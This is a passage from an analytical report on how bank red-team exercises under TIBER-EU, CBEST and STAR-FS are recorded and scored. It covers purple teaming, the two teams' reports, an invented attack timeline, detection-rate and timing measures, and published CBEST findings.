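The ECB argues for continuing mainly on practical grounds. A test takes a lot of time, money and effort to prepare, and abandoning it would waste most of the opportunity to learn. If the defenders catch the red team in the second week, the bank has good evidence that it can detect that method of entry, but none about what would happen if another attacker got further. Even a cooperative attack on the payment system might reveal that nobody is monitoring it.

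Defenders who join a purple team know about the test, and the European Commission expects this to alter the outcome. The ECB recognizes this drawback and treats the method as a last resort. It says its guidance draws on experience from numerous tests, but here it relies on judgement and does not compare what banks learned from tests that continued with what they learned from tests that stopped.

A bank has a strong reason to continue the test after detection, since a flaw is worth finding whether or not the defenders knew that someone was looking for it. An assessor who wants to measure stealth has a weaker reason, because that measurement depends mainly on the defenders not knowing about the test. How much the later stages can still contribute depends on how the two teams work together.

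The ECB recommends a method called "catch-and-release" for the final stage of a test, when repeated detections have blocked the red team's accounts and tools and it is too late to try a completely different approach. Suppose the red team has broken into a production server but has not yet copied any data, and the defenders keep isolating the machine. The parties open a direct channel between the two teams and agree on which machines are included. When the defenders see suspicious activity on one of these machines, they send the evidence to the red team, which says whether it was responsible. If it was, the defenders release the machine and the attack continues. The parties may instead agree to practise another response, such as a forensic investigation.

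A detection under these conditions is weak evidence about stealth. The defenders know that an intruder is present and roughly where to look, so they may spot an action they would otherwise have overlooked. The red team's answers also teach them which signs to look for, which no real attacker would do. A missed action is more informative. If defenders who are actively searching for a red team fail to see it copy a file, they would probably have missed it without the warning too. This inference isn't certain, since people who know that an attack is harmless may not search very hard, but it gives the assessor a reason to give misses more weight than detections.

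The European Commission names two other methods. War gaming uses more complex scenarios to test strategic decisions, such as whether to close a service to customers. In a collaborative proof of concept, the two teams jointly check a particular security measure, tool or technique. Both methods can improve a bank's defences, but they are closer to training and engineering than to a contest between an intruder and a defender, so an assessor could learn little about stealth from them.

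Time spent on limited purple teaming counts towards the 12-week minimum for the attack phase, and the European Commission sets no limit on how many of those weeks it may take up. If the parties switch to purple teaming after seven weeks and continue for another five, the bank has met the minimum, although the defenders were unaware of the test for only seven weeks. The bank's summary for the authority must mention the purple teaming, the conditions under which it took place, and any leg-ups. The attestation must give the length of the attack phase in days but need not mention purple teaming or leg-ups. An authority in another country that saw only the attestation could not tell this test from one in which the red team worked in secret, and without help, for all 84 days.

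## Recording each attack step from both sides

The attestation leaves out almost everything that happened during those 84 days. The red team and the defenders each write a longer report with the detail, because neither side saw the whole attack. The red team knows what it did and when, but usually can't see whether a monitoring tool raised an alert or an analyst read it. The defenders have the alerts, but until the attack phase ends they don't know which of the many odd events on their network belonged to the test. Under TIBER-EU, the red team writes its report first, so the defenders can check it against their own records step by step.

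### What the red team reports

Under the European Union's Delegated Regulation, the red team has four weeks from the end of the attack phase to send its report to the control team, which passes it to the blue team and the test manager. The red team must list the flags it reached and those it missed, the routes and techniques that worked and those that failed, any departures from the test plan, and any leg-ups. Measuring stealth needs the failures, because a list of only successful steps would leave out the attempts that the defenders stopped and make the intruder look stealthier than it was.

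The testers must also report everything they know about what the blue team did to reconstruct the attack or limit its effects, but they may know very little. If a stolen account stops working on a Thursday, they can guess that somebody closed it, but an analyst may have been watching it since Monday, or a routine password change may have locked the testers out.

For each scenario, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also asks testers to describe the techniques they used to stay hidden, judge whether the bank's detection was adequate, and state how sophisticated an attacker would have needed to be to carry out the attack. The guidance gives the example of a test that imitates a nation state when an intermediate hacker with existing tools would have been enough.

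The last item helps a reader interpret a missed intrusion. If nobody notices a crude attack made with well-known tools, the bank probably has weak defences, and the result is weak evidence of the intruder's skill. The list of hiding techniques helps in a similar way, because a red team that went unnoticed without taking precautions may have been lucky. But these are the testers' opinions of their own work, and the ECB gives them no scale for sophistication and no standard for adequate detection. It also leaves all three items off its list of required content, so the testers could omit them and still submit a complete report.

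The red team backs its account with evidence such as screenshots and log files with timestamps, and gives the blue team a timeline to work from. The timeline should be precise, because defenders can do little with an entry like "moved to a server in week five" but can search for a login to a named server at 14:05 on a given date.

### What the defenders add

The blue team can start its report once it has a draft of the red team's. It must finish within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase, which leaves six weeks if the red team takes the full four weeks allowed for its own report. Analysts who work by hand can need several weeks to turn a red team's report into new detection rules, according to *Lockbox* (2026), a paper on processing confidential files in the cloud. Writing the blue team's report is a different task, but it starts with the same close reading, so six weeks is not much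 time.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the defenders place their own actions alongside the red team's timeline. For each step they noticed, they should say which tool caught it, whether the tool blocked it automatically, what the staff did next and how far they escalated the incident. The ECB wants them to support this with evidence such as incident tickets, which a security team opens for each incident and updates as it works. A ticket is better evidence than an analyst's memory because the analyst wrote it before learning of the test.

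For the steps they missed, the defenders compare the red team's timeline with their logs and explain why their controls failed. The ECB suggests searching all the log databases one attack step at a time. This can reveal actions that a system recorded but nobody detected, perhaps because the bank had not connected that system to its central monitoring or had no rule to detect that kind of activity.

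The Delegated Regulation requires the blue team to supply log entries only for the actions it detected, whereas the ECB also wants any entries for the attack steps it missed. A record that meets only the legal requirement may therefore not distinguish an action that left no trace from one that was logged but went unnoticed. The bank needs to know which happened, because the first calls for new logging and the second for a new alert rule. Anyone assessing the intruder also needs to know, because an intruder who leaves traces depends more on the defenders failing to read them.

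The ECB also asks the defenders to report any hunting for intruders and any changes to firewalls or detection rules during or after the attack. If they found a file the red team left behind, they should say when and where they found it and whether the red team had told them about it. The ECB says an optional description of how the blue team is organised, which work the bank outsources and what logs the team can see may also help.

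### Replaying the attack and settling disputes

The defenders can accept, partly accept, add to or reject the red team's findings. They must justify any rejection and discuss it with the testers in the replay exercise. They may also agree with a finding but reject the proposed fix, for instance because the red team doesn't know why the bank delayed a control.

The replay follows the timeline from the two reports. The control team takes part, along with the test manager if possible. The blue team can ask how each attack step worked, and the testers discuss what they might have achieved with more time. By law, the replay, the closing purple teaming and the blue team's report share a ten-week deadline. The ECB strongly recommends holding the replay and purple teaming after the report is largely complete, so the blue team has to leave time for them within its six weeks.

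Documents can settle many factual disagreements. If the red team claims that nobody noticed a login, the blue team may produce a ticket that an analyst opened about it two minutes later. If the blue team claims to have caught a network scan on Tuesday and the red team's log shows no scan that day, the alert had some other cause. It doesn't count as a detection of the red team, and the bank should check whether it had a real intruder.

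Disagreements about causes are harder to resolve. The red team might blame a dismissed alert on poor analysis, while the blue team replies that the same rule had produced 400 false alarms that month, and both could be right. The ECB describes the red team's analysis of root causes as provisional and based on judgement, meant to give the blue team something to respond to. It also warns that the blue team may struggle to switch from defending to cooperating straight after the attack, so hurt pride may explain some of its early objections to the analysis.

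The ECB's guidance on the two reports does not name anyone to settle a dispute that remains after the replay. The test manager checks that the reports contain the required information and can give feedback, but this does not establish which team is right. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), the bank includes the blue team's views and later reflections in its summary for senior management and the authorities, so a disagreement can remain visible. The summary leaves out the technical detail, so anyone who has only the summary can't check how the teams classified a particular step. The bank keeps the two full reports and must at least let the test manager read them on its premises.

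CBEST relies more on the testers. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, they generally deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing the attack. In that time they also assess the firm's detection and response, partly by interviewing the security operations centre and the incident response team. The firm cannot vet that assessment before the regulator receives it. The control group can raise errors in the draft test report with the regulator before or during the review workshop, and the testers correct them in the final version.

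With the quicker timetable, defenders describe events while they still remember them, and the firm has less opportunity to make the results look better. But the defenders are only interviewed and don't write their own report, so the testers decide which of the defenders' explanations to include. TIBER-EU gives the defenders more time and has them write a report, but that also leaves more opportunity to improve how the results look. Ideally, an assessor would have both the early interviews and the defenders' own report.

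### Repeating steps in the closing purple teaming

In the purple teaming after the replay, the two teams might discuss what would have happened if a failed email had worked, or try a new variation of the attack on live systems. The most useful exercise for checking the record is to repeat a step from the original attack while both teams watch.

For example, the red team might run a password-stealing program again while an analyst watches the monitoring tools. If nothing appears, the teams have good evidence that the bank doesn't log this activity. They can then switch on more logging and try again. To make this easier, the ECB prefers that the bank and the testers wait until both exercises are over before they start restoring the affected systems.

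Repeating an attack step does not show how stealthy the original was, because the defenders now expect the step. The repeat fairly tests the logging only if the systems haven't changed. A program that left no trace in March may set off an alert in June because an engineer wrote a new rule in May. The blue team's list of configuration changes is therefore important for interpreting the repeat.

### Five outcomes for an attack step

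The ECB lists five kinds of activity that the teams might repeat:

- actions that did not show up in the logs
- actions that appeared in the logs but that the defenders did not detect
- actions that triggered an alert that the defenders failed to triage properly, meaning that they misjudged its cause or urgency
- actions that met an ineffective response
- actions that met an effective response, but only after the attackers had achieved their aim

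The ECB offers these as topics for practice and not as a scale, and they cover only the defenders' failures. Adding the successes gives five possible outcomes for an attack step:

- **No log:** the defenders can find no record of the action, even after the red team tells them when and where it happened.
- **Logged without alert:** a system recorded the action, but no tool or person flagged it.
- **Alerted but dismissed:** a tool or person flagged the action, but the defenders ignored the alert or decided that it was harmless.
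- **Recognized:** the defenders concluded that an intrusion was under way, but did not cut off the intruder's access.
- **Contained:** the defenders cut off the access that the intruder was using.

The ECB's two kinds of failed response fall under the last two outcomes. If the response was ineffective, the step still counts as recognized as long as the defenders understood what they were facing. If the response worked but came too late, the step counts as contained, so the record must also include the time of containment and whether the intruder had already reached the flag.

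Steps don't always pass through these outcomes in order. Security software may block a malicious program without anyone looking into it, which is containment without recognition. An employee may report a strange phone call that no computer logged. Although the five labels are a convenient shorthand, it is safer to record separately whether and when each step led to a log entry, an alert, recognition and containment.

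When defenders discover a step later, the teams also need to record the date of the discovery. Defenders who recognize an intrusion in week seven may trace it back to a login in week two. They deserve credit for the investigation, but the intruder still had five weeks of unnoticed access. If the teams only changed the earlier step's label from "logged" to "recognized", the record would no longer show that delay.

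### An invented test, step by step

In the following invented example, the red team tries to copy data from a bank's payment system. This is one scenario from a 12-week attack phase.

| Day | Red team's account | Defenders' records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sends a phishing email | An employee reports it; an analyst dismisses it as spam | Alerted but dismissed |
| 10 | Receives a leg-up: a foothold on a work laptop | None | Not an attack step |
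| 11 | Opens a command channel from the laptop | Entries in the web traffic log | Logged without alert |
| 18 | Reads passwords from the laptop's memory | None | No log |
| 25 | Steals a Kerberos ticket | A ticket request in the login server's log | Logged without alert |
| 33 | Moves to a server | An alert, which an analyst closes as maintenance | Alerted but dismissed |
| 47 | Uses a privileged account | An alert on day 47, recognition on day 49, account closed on day 50 | Recognized, then contained |
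| 54 | Receives a second leg-up: an account on the payment network | None | Not an attack step |
| 60 | Enters the payment system | A login in the system's log | Logged without alert |
| 66 | Starts to extract data | Recognition and containment on the same day | Recognized and contained |

The red team knew that the phishing email on day 3 had failed because nobody opened the attachment, but it couldn't tell whether anyone had found the email suspicious. The blue team's report shows that an employee had flagged it as suspicious and that an analyst wrongly dismissed the warning. Without that report, the test record would omit the first alert.

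The leg-ups on days 10 and 54 have no outcome because the red team didn't have to get past the defenders to obtain them. They stay in the timeline because every later step depends on the access they provided.

The command channel on day 11 lets the testers control the laptop from outside. A program on the laptop regularly contacts the red team's server to collect instructions. The bank's web traffic log records the server's domain name, but the defenders find the entries only after the testers tell them what to search for.

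Such log entries can be deleted before anyone looks at them. The first entries for the command channel date from day 11, and the red team's report may not arrive until day 112, when they are 101 days old. A bank that deletes these logs after 90 days would find nothing from day 11 and might wrongly record "no log" for the step. If the blue team stops all deletion on day 84, when the attack phase ends and it learns of the test, the entries are only 73 days old and survive.

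Only the red team has evidence of the password theft on day 18, and the blue team's search found nothing. The step is worth revisiting in the closing purple teaming, where the teams can check whether the laptop's security software records this kind of activity at all.

The Day 25 step relies on Kerberos, a system that lets a user log in once and then receive digital tickets for other network services. Part of each ticket is encrypted with a key derived from the service account's password. An attacker with an ordinary account can request a ticket and try millions of passwords on it offline until one fits, which testers call "Kerberoasting". The ECB uses it as the sample entry in an optional template for the blue team, with spaces for recent detection, possible detection and possible prevention. The defenders can find the ticket request in the log, but it doesn't stand out because legitimate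 users make such requests all day.

The red team thought its move to a server on day 33 had gone unnoticed, but an analyst's ticket shows that a tool raised an alert and the analyst blamed maintenance. The defenders had another alert on day 47 and recognized the intrusion on day 49. The red team noticed only that the privileged account, whose password it had worked out from the Kerberos ticket, stopped working on day 50. From this it might conclude that the defenders caught it that day.

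The defenders also need to record what they changed after closing the account on day 50. Extra staff or new rules might help explain why they quickly recognised the data extraction on day 66. Such changes would also make the red team's undetected login on day 60 more impressive, since it would have got past a more watchful defence. The timeline for day 66 needs to include hours, because cutting the connection at noon would be too late to contain the intruder if the red team had copied the target file at eleven.

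### What remains subjective

Even if both teams are honest and keep perfect logs, somebody has to decide where one attack step ends and the next begins. In TIBER-EU the red team largely decides this, because the blue team responds to the steps in the red team's report. The Kerberos theft, for example, could be one step or two. The ticket request took place on the bank's network and left a log entry, but the testers guessed the password on their own computer, where the bank could not see it. Counting the guessing as a separate step with no log would make the red team look stealthier even though it did nothing differently. Similarly, the command channel might contact the red team's server hundreds of times, which an assessor could count as one step or several hundred.

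The ECB wants the red team to describe its scenarios in line with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each attack technique a name and number. Using the catalogue helps two teams agree that they are talking about Kerberoasting, but not on whether Kerberoasting five accounts is one step or five. This matters less in an ordinary TIBER-EU test, where nobody scores the intruder, but a red team with a stealth score at stake would have a reason to divide its quiet work into many steps and its noisy work into few. Agreeing on the steps before the attack would limit this, although it wouldn't cover the steps that a red team improvises.

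Hindsight especially affects the blue team, because it reads the red team's report before writing its own. Once the defenders know that the alert on day 33 was real, the analyst's decision to close it looks careless, even if most similar alerts were harmless. They may also come to believe they were suspicious all along. Tickets can correct false memories, but an ambiguous note such as "looks odd, check later" can still be read too generously. A strict assessor would count an intrusion as recognized only if the defenders wrote down that conclusion or acted on it before they learned of the test.

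Knowing what to search for can also make a trace look more useful than it was. The web log on day 11 contained the red team's domain name, but perhaps also 50,000 others. The label "logged without alert" applies both to this entry and to one that any competent analyst would have questioned. Defenders can address the difference in the ECB template's space for how the bank might have detected a technique, but they still have to judge how realistic their answer is.

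Tests are also hard to compare because the ECB lets both teams write in any format as long as they include the required information. One bank may list every alert as a detection, while another lists only the incidents its staff recognised. Someone comparing the two would have to go back to the tickets. The UK authorities provide a template for the testers' report in their sister scheme, STAR-FS, and the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) lists better standardisation as one of its aims.

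*Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (Bianchi, Bassetti and Spognardi, 2023) proposes much stricter formats for cyber ranges, which are artificial networks built for attack and defence exercises. The red team records the technique, target, start time and outcome of each attack. The blue team records the technique it thinks it saw, the target, its response and the time its detection began. Software compares the two forms and gives partial credit if the defenders named a related technique. It calculates how quickly they responded from the two reported start times.

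With fixed fields, an organiser could compare many teams without reading every report. But Bianchi and colleagues describe only a design. They leave a working scoring platform for future work and give no results from an exercise. Their forms also suit training better than measuring stealth. The blue team reports only the attacks it detected, so an organiser can't tell from the forms whether an undetected action left no log or left one that nobody noticed. The forms also have no field for leg-ups, so in the invented test the software would have no record that the control team had let the red team in twice.

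## Turning the record into measures of detection

The two teams' reports describe an attack in detail, but a board or a supervisor usually wants something shorter, such as a rating, a percentage or a number of days. The UK authorities have a standard form that covers some of these measures, but TIBER-EU has no equivalent, so readers of its reports have to work out their own figures. Under either scheme, somebody must decide what counts as a detection and when to start timing, and these decisions can make the same attack look like a success or a failure for the defenders.

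### The UK's Detection and Response Assessment

The Bank of England lists assessing a firm's detection and response among the tasks a red team should complete to meet CBEST's minimum criteria, but the annex that sets out those criteria doesn't mention this assessment. In STAR-FS, the assessment is optional.

The Bank wanted this kind of evidence from the start. When CBEST launched, Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework* reported that the scheme would assess how effective firms' detection and recovery processes were. The regulators also use the assessments to study the whole sector. For instance, the Bank's *2023 CBEST thematic* bases its findings on them and on the penetration test results.

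The CBEST form is hard to find publicly, but the Bank of England has published the STAR-FS form. The two are probably similar, because the Bank's STAR-FS guide describes the indicators as part of a wider assessment within CBEST.

The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Assessment Guide* (2024) contains only one scored item, a rating of the firm's security operations centre:

- **Low:** the firm has no such centre.
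- **Medium:** it has one, but limitations reduce the centre's ability to analyse system logs.
- **High:** the centre monitors all activity and has enough capacity to analyse every alert and log.

This rating describes what the centre is equipped to do, which may differ from what it did during the test. A bank could earn a high rating and still miss the whole attack if its analysts misjudged every alert. In the invented test from the previous section, the password theft on day 18 left no log, so the bank can't claim to monitor all activity and would rate medium. It might reach high by adding the missing logs, even if its analysts kept dismissing alerts as maintenance. The scale is also coarse, because a large bank almost certainly has a security operations centre, which leaves it only two possible ratings.

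The rest of the form has no scores. The testers record when the firm detected each attempt to target its network and each intrusion, what it did next, what it thought had caused each breach, and how it detected each intrusion. Detection is "active" if it came from security processes, "passive" if it came from something else, such as an unexplained load on a server, and "externally informed" if the testers told the firm. The form also covers when and how the firm contained each breach, whether the test caused any outages, and how many critical and non-critical systems the testers compromised. The firm then explains which extra controls would have let it detect each intrusion and what it has changed since.

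For the invented test, the main answers might be as follows.

| Question | Possible answer | What the assessor has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| When did the firm detect targeting? | Day 3 | Whether an employee's report counts if an analyst dismissed it |
| When did it detect each intrusion? | Days 49 and 66 | Whether the alerts on days 33 and 47 count |
| How did it detect them? | Actively | How to classify a warning from an ordinary employee |
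| When did it contain each breach? | Days 50 and 66 | Whether the data had already left on day 66 |
| How many non-critical systems fell? | 2, the laptop and the server | Whether to include the laptop, since the control team provided the foothold |
| How many critical systems fell? | 1, the payment system | Whether it fell at all, since the control team supplied an account on that network |

The guide doesn't define detection, targeting or intrusion, so two testers could fill in the form differently for the same attack. The form also has no field for when each intrusion began. An assessor can use the dates of detection and containment to work out how long containment took, but needs the testers' own log to work out how long detection took.

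The firm also has a say in its rating. In CBEST, the testers broadly follow the procedure for assessing a firm's threat intelligence, in which the firm first rates itself and gathers evidence. The assessor then challenges the scores, partly by comparing the firm with similar ones, and a certified attack manager vouches for the final result. An older edition of the Bank of England's CBEST guide asked firms for evidence only where they rated themselves medium or high. That is a reasonable safeguard against firms overrating themselves, but it would not catch a firm that rates itself too low.

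Under that older edition, the authorities also used the same form to review the testers, and did not share the results with the firm. The current guide describes an assessment of the firm only. The older review came closer to rating the intruder, but it was meant to check that the testers could deliver the agreed service, so a red team could have passed even if the defenders caught it in the first week.

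### Evidence without a score in TIBER-EU

The ECB asks for evidence and expert judgement, such as the red team's opinion on whether detection was adequate, instead of a rating. It also requires the red team to sort each finding under one of five functions defined by NIST, the US standards institute (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and then grade it by criticality and complexity. The team should consider the weakness's technical severity, how close it is to a critical system and what further damage it could lead to.

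Counting the serious findings under "detect" would measure the number of weaknesses, not how often the defenders missed the intruder, because one missing alert rule might explain ten missed steps and a single missed step might have three causes. Findings also concentrate on what went wrong. The ECB partly corrects for this by asking for the bank's summary to include the blue team's detections and any strong controls the testers could not get around.

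TIBER-EU gives an assessor better data than the STAR-FS form does, because a blue team report that follows the ECB's specification covers misses as well as detections. An assessor with access to the full red team and blue team reports can calculate almost any measure from them. The bank's summary may not be enough, because it gives only a high-level timeline.

### Counting the steps that defenders noticed

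The invented test had eight attack steps, not counting the two leg-ups. Four steps drew an alert or a report, on days 3, 33, 47 and 66, and two of those four led to recognition. Three steps appeared only in the logs, and one left no log. The bank could say that it detected 50% of the steps if an alert or a report is enough, 25% if detection requires recognition, or 88% if any trace in its records counts.

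These figures are more useful together than separately. Seven of the eight steps left a trace, four of those seven drew an alert or report, and two of those four led to recognition. Multiplying the fractions gives the overall recognition rate:

7/8 × 4/7 × 2/4 = 2/8, or 25%

The bank loses the most steps at the last two stages. Perfect logging would make only one more step visible, whereas better alert rules and better judgement by analysts could each help much more. A bank with excellent analysts and hardly any logs would have the same overall rate of 25% but need very different fixes.

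The rates also depend on which steps the assessor includes.

| Steps included | Alert or report | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| The 7 steps after the first foothold | 3 of 7 (43%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| All steps, with the Kerberos theft split in two | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| The 6 steps before the second leg-up | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| The 2 steps after the second leg-up | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

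The phishing email drew a report but no recognition, so it counts as a success for alerts and a failure for recognition. Leaving it out makes the bank's alerts look worse and its recognition look better.

An assessor could count footholds instead of steps. The red team had two, the laptop and the account on the payment network, and the defenders eventually recognized the intrusion from both. That gives a recognition rate of 100%, whereas counting steps in the same record gave 25%. The count of footholds would be more useful to a supervisor who wants to know whether an intruder can stay in the network indefinitely, while an engineer looking for gaps in the monitoring would learn more from the count of steps.

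Defenders can also have a good chance of catching an intruder even if their recognition rate per step is low. Suppose they have a 25% chance of recognizing each step, independent of the others. An intruder who needs eight steps would have about a 10% chance (0.75^8) of completing them all unrecognized. The defenders would therefore catch about nine in ten such intruders at some point, though perhaps too late.

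The percentages describe a single test, which is far too small to support such a forecast. Even if the eight steps were independent, two recognitions out of eight would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 65% for the true recognition rate. At the lower end, roughly three-quarters of intruders would complete all eight steps unrecognized, and at the upper end almost none would. The steps also aren't independent, since an analyst who has seen one odd event is more likely to recognize the next.

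### Choosing when the clock starts and stops

Measures of time avoid the problem of dividing the attack into steps, but they need a start and an end. Several choices of start and end would be reasonable in the invented test.

| Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email, day 3 | Employee's report, day 3 | 0 days |
| Phishing email, day 3 | Recognition, day 49 | 46 days |
| Foothold on the laptop, day 10 | Recognition, day 49 | 39 days |
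| First alert inside the network, day 33 | Recognition, day 49 | 16 days |
| Use of the privileged account, day 47 | Recognition, day 49 | 2 days |
| Recognition, day 49 | Containment, day 50 | 1 day |

The bank could truthfully say that it detected the attack on the day it began, but this would be misleading because an analyst dismissed the report and the bank did nothing to stop the intruder. If detection time is measured to the first alert, a bank can also shorten it by switching on more alerts, even if its analysts can't keep up with them.

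Ending the count at recognition measures the defence better, but the result also depends on when the count starts. The 46 days from the first email include a week in which the red team had no access to the network. Counting from the foothold gives 39 days and covers only the period when the team could have done harm, which security companies call "dwell time".

The control team's decisions also affect the two figures differently. If it had granted the laptop foothold a week later, and all later events had also been delayed by a week, the time from the first email would have risen to 53 days, while the time from the foothold would have stayed at 39. An assessor interested in the intruder's behaviour inside the network should therefore measure time from the foothold, and state that the control team provided it.

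After the first internal alert, the bank took 16 days to understand the warning. This delay is a useful measure of its analysts' judgement, but not of the intruder's stealth. An intruder that avoided every alert until day 48 and was recognised the next day would have a delay of only one day, although it had stayed hidden for longer than the red team did.

The two days counted from the use of the privileged account make the defenders look better than any other measure that ends in recognition. This measure covers how quickly they understood the step that gave the intruder away, but not the steps they had missed. Vendors of security tools have a reason to prefer this starting point, since a tool that misses most of an attack can still respond quickly to the part it detects.

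Containment took only a day after recognition, but by then the red team had been inside for 40 days. Closing the account seems to have worked, because the red team needed another leg-up four days later. The containment on day 66 is harder to judge without the exact hours.

### Why the second recognition looks faster

The defenders recognized the data extraction on day 66, 12 days after the second leg-up. Their previous recognition came 39 days after the foothold. The record doesn't support concluding from this difference that the bank became three times faster or that the red team became clumsier.

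By day 54, the defenders had caught one intruder and were probably looking for another. The control team had also placed the red team on the payment network, close to its target, so the red team had fewer steps left. The red team took five steps between the first leg-up and the first recognition, but only two between the second leg-up and the second recognition. Copying a lot of data may also be easier to notice than requesting a Kerberos ticket. Any of these differences could explain the shorter time, even if the red team's skill and the bank's tools had stayed the same.

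The time to recognition also depends on where the clock starts. It was 12 days from the second leg-up, but the red team waited for the first six of those before logging in to the payment system. Counting from that login gives six days, and counting from the extraction gives less than one. If the red team had waited another month before logging in, the time from the leg-up would have risen to about 42 days, although the red team would have done nothing to hide except wait. Measures of time therefore reward inactivity. An assessor who also reports how far the intruder got can tell a patient intruder from an idle one.

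Averaging the two recognition times makes things worse. The average is 25.5 days when measured from each leg-up and one day when measured from the step that revealed the intruder. Neither figure describes anything that happened in the test, and both combine a time for defenders who had no reason to expect an intruder with a time for defenders who had just caught one. It is better to report the two times separately and note what the defenders knew at the start of each.

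### Detections that came from the testers

The STAR-FS category for detections that depended on the testers disclosing their actions has no real equivalent in an ordinary attack. Police or a supplier might warn a bank about a real intruder, but the intruder would rarely explain what it had done. The category matters because almost every step the defenders missed can look like a detection once the testers disclose it.

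In the invented test, the red team's report reaches the defenders on day 112. They can then find traces of seven of the eight steps, including the command channel they had overlooked for more than three months. If the bank counted all seven as detections, its rate would be 88%, although it had recognized only two on its own.

The average delay would also change. The defenders recognized two steps themselves, on average one day after each step occurred. If the bank entered day 112 as the date of detection for the other five, the average would rise to about 61 days, mostly because of the time the red team took to write its report. If the testers had delivered the report two weeks earlier, the average would have been about 51 days, without any change in the attack or the defence.

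Leaving those five steps out doesn't help either, because it gives a flattering average of one day. It is more accurate to record each step as unrecognized when the attack phase ended and the defenders learned of the test. An assessor can still record what the defenders found later, since it shows which logs exist, but should keep it separate from what they found without help.

Disclosure can also happen during the attack. In catch-and-release, the defenders notice the activity themselves, but the red team confirms what it was. An assessor could credit the defenders with an alert and record that they recognized the attack with the red team's help.

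The STAR-FS definition is too narrow for some of these cases because it mentions only the tester. If a control team member hints to an analyst that a certain server is worth checking, the analyst may find the intruder within an hour using ordinary security tools. The form would let the testers call this active detection, and its separate question about leaks would bring the hint to light only if somebody admitted to it. For measuring stealth, a tip from anyone who knows about the test should count as disclosure.

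Passive detection deserves its own category because it is weak evidence of a good defence but strong evidence of a noisy intruder. Suppose an engineer investigates a slow server and finds the red team's program using most of its processing power. The bank's supervisors should give the bank little credit, since its security monitoring missed the program. The intruder still failed to stay hidden, because the program slowed the server enough for somebody to notice.

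### Comparing results between tests

The Bank of England describes the STAR-FS form as a way for testers to make a "benchmark assessment" of firms, and as a source of data about the whole sector. It cautions that the assessment is objective only to the extent that STAR-FS can be used for that purpose. Every tester answers the same questions, so the answers are easier to compare than free-form reports. But without common definitions, one bank might report a detection time of zero days and another 46 days for identical attacks.

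Even with shared definitions, an assessor comparing two banks would need the testers' log and the defenders' report from each to tell whether a shorter detection time came from better analysts or a less careful intruder.

More regulators may soon face these choices. *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services* (Healy, 2026) announces a guide intended partly for supervisors who are exploring or developing such schemes, and describes the tests as a way to assess protection, detection and response. If supervisors start and stop the clock at different points, their detection times will not be comparable, just as the 0, 39 and 46 days from the single invented test are not.

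## What the published results show

Outsiders can seldom compare detection times, because regulators publish lessons from these tests but very few numbers. CBEST began in 2014, but the FCA, one of the authorities behind the scheme, says the 2023 edition of its annual thematic report on common findings was the first that the UK regulators published in full. The law firm Linklaters (2023), in *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings*, noted that the regulators had previously shared CBEST results only with the firms taking part.

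### The 2025 CBEST findings

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), last updated in January 2026, covers 13 assessments of firms including banks, insurers, asset managers and operators of financial infrastructure. The regulators grouped the most significant findings into five areas, one of which is detection and response.

Testers exploited poorly tuned monitoring and alerting, including in endpoint detection software, which watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour. Firms with this weakness were less able to spot an attack in its early stages. "Poorly tuned" could mean that alert rules were too narrow to catch the intruder's actions, or so broad that analysts started dismissing alerts because of the many false alarms. The Bank doesn't distinguish between the two, so a reader can't tell whether the testers avoided triggering alerts or triggered alerts that analysts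 dismissed.

Some firms also failed to detect testers extracting data. Others didn't inspect their network traffic properly, which let testers disguise malicious activity as legitimate traffic or make outbound connections from unmonitored devices. The command channel in the invented test was hidden in a similar way, because its entries in the web log looked like thousands of others.

The regulators also mapped the testers' methods to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue for the first time. To escape detection, testers encrypted or disguised files and made malicious programs look like legitimate ones. They moved between machines using valid passwords and ordinary remote access tools. The regulators identified 469 "successful tactics" across the 13 assessments.

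The same publication contains advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, with examples of real intruders such as Volt Typhoon, a group that has targeted critical infrastructure in the US. These examples come from the Centre's knowledge of real attacks, so they aren't evidence of what the red teams did.

### What the 469 successes leave out

The 469 successes average 36 per assessment, but the regulators don't explain how they counted them. In ATT&CK, a tactic is a broad aim, such as moving to another machine, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATT&CK has fewer than 20 tactics, so the regulators probably counted each time a team achieved one, or counted techniques instead.

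A more serious problem is that the regulators don't say how many attempts the testers made. The 469 successes would be a 94% success rate if there were 500 attempts, but 23% if there were 2,000. Neither rate would measure stealth, because a step can succeed while the defenders watch it happen. The regulators also don't say how many of the successes drew an alert or led to recognition.

Even with that number, a stealth rate calculated only from successful steps would overstate the intruder's stealth. Suppose the testers made 600 attempts, of which the defenders recognized 131 in time to block them and another 47 too late. The remaining 422 unrecognized attempts would be 90% of the 469 successful steps but only 70% of all attempts.

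The regulators also publish no figures for detection times or leg-ups, so nobody outside the scheme can tell how many of the successes, if any, came after a control group gave the testers access.

The findings can still support the narrower claim that skilled testers have extracted data from some of the UK's most important financial firms without those firms detecting it. One well-documented case would be enough to show that this can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires the missing counts.

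### Comparing the yearly reports

Several of the 2025 findings also appear in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), but the 2023 edition lists rather different ones. The weaknesses most relevant to stealth are listed below.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing logs, or logs kept too briefly | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Poorly tuned endpoint software | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
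| Undetected data extraction | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Malicious traffic hidden in ordinary traffic | Not listed | Listed under network security | Listed under detection and response |
| Intruders able to follow the defenders' response | Incident records too easy to access | Lack of communication channels for responders | Not listed |
| Difficulty containing a detected intruder | Too few specialist staff | Weak containment of the testers | Not listed |

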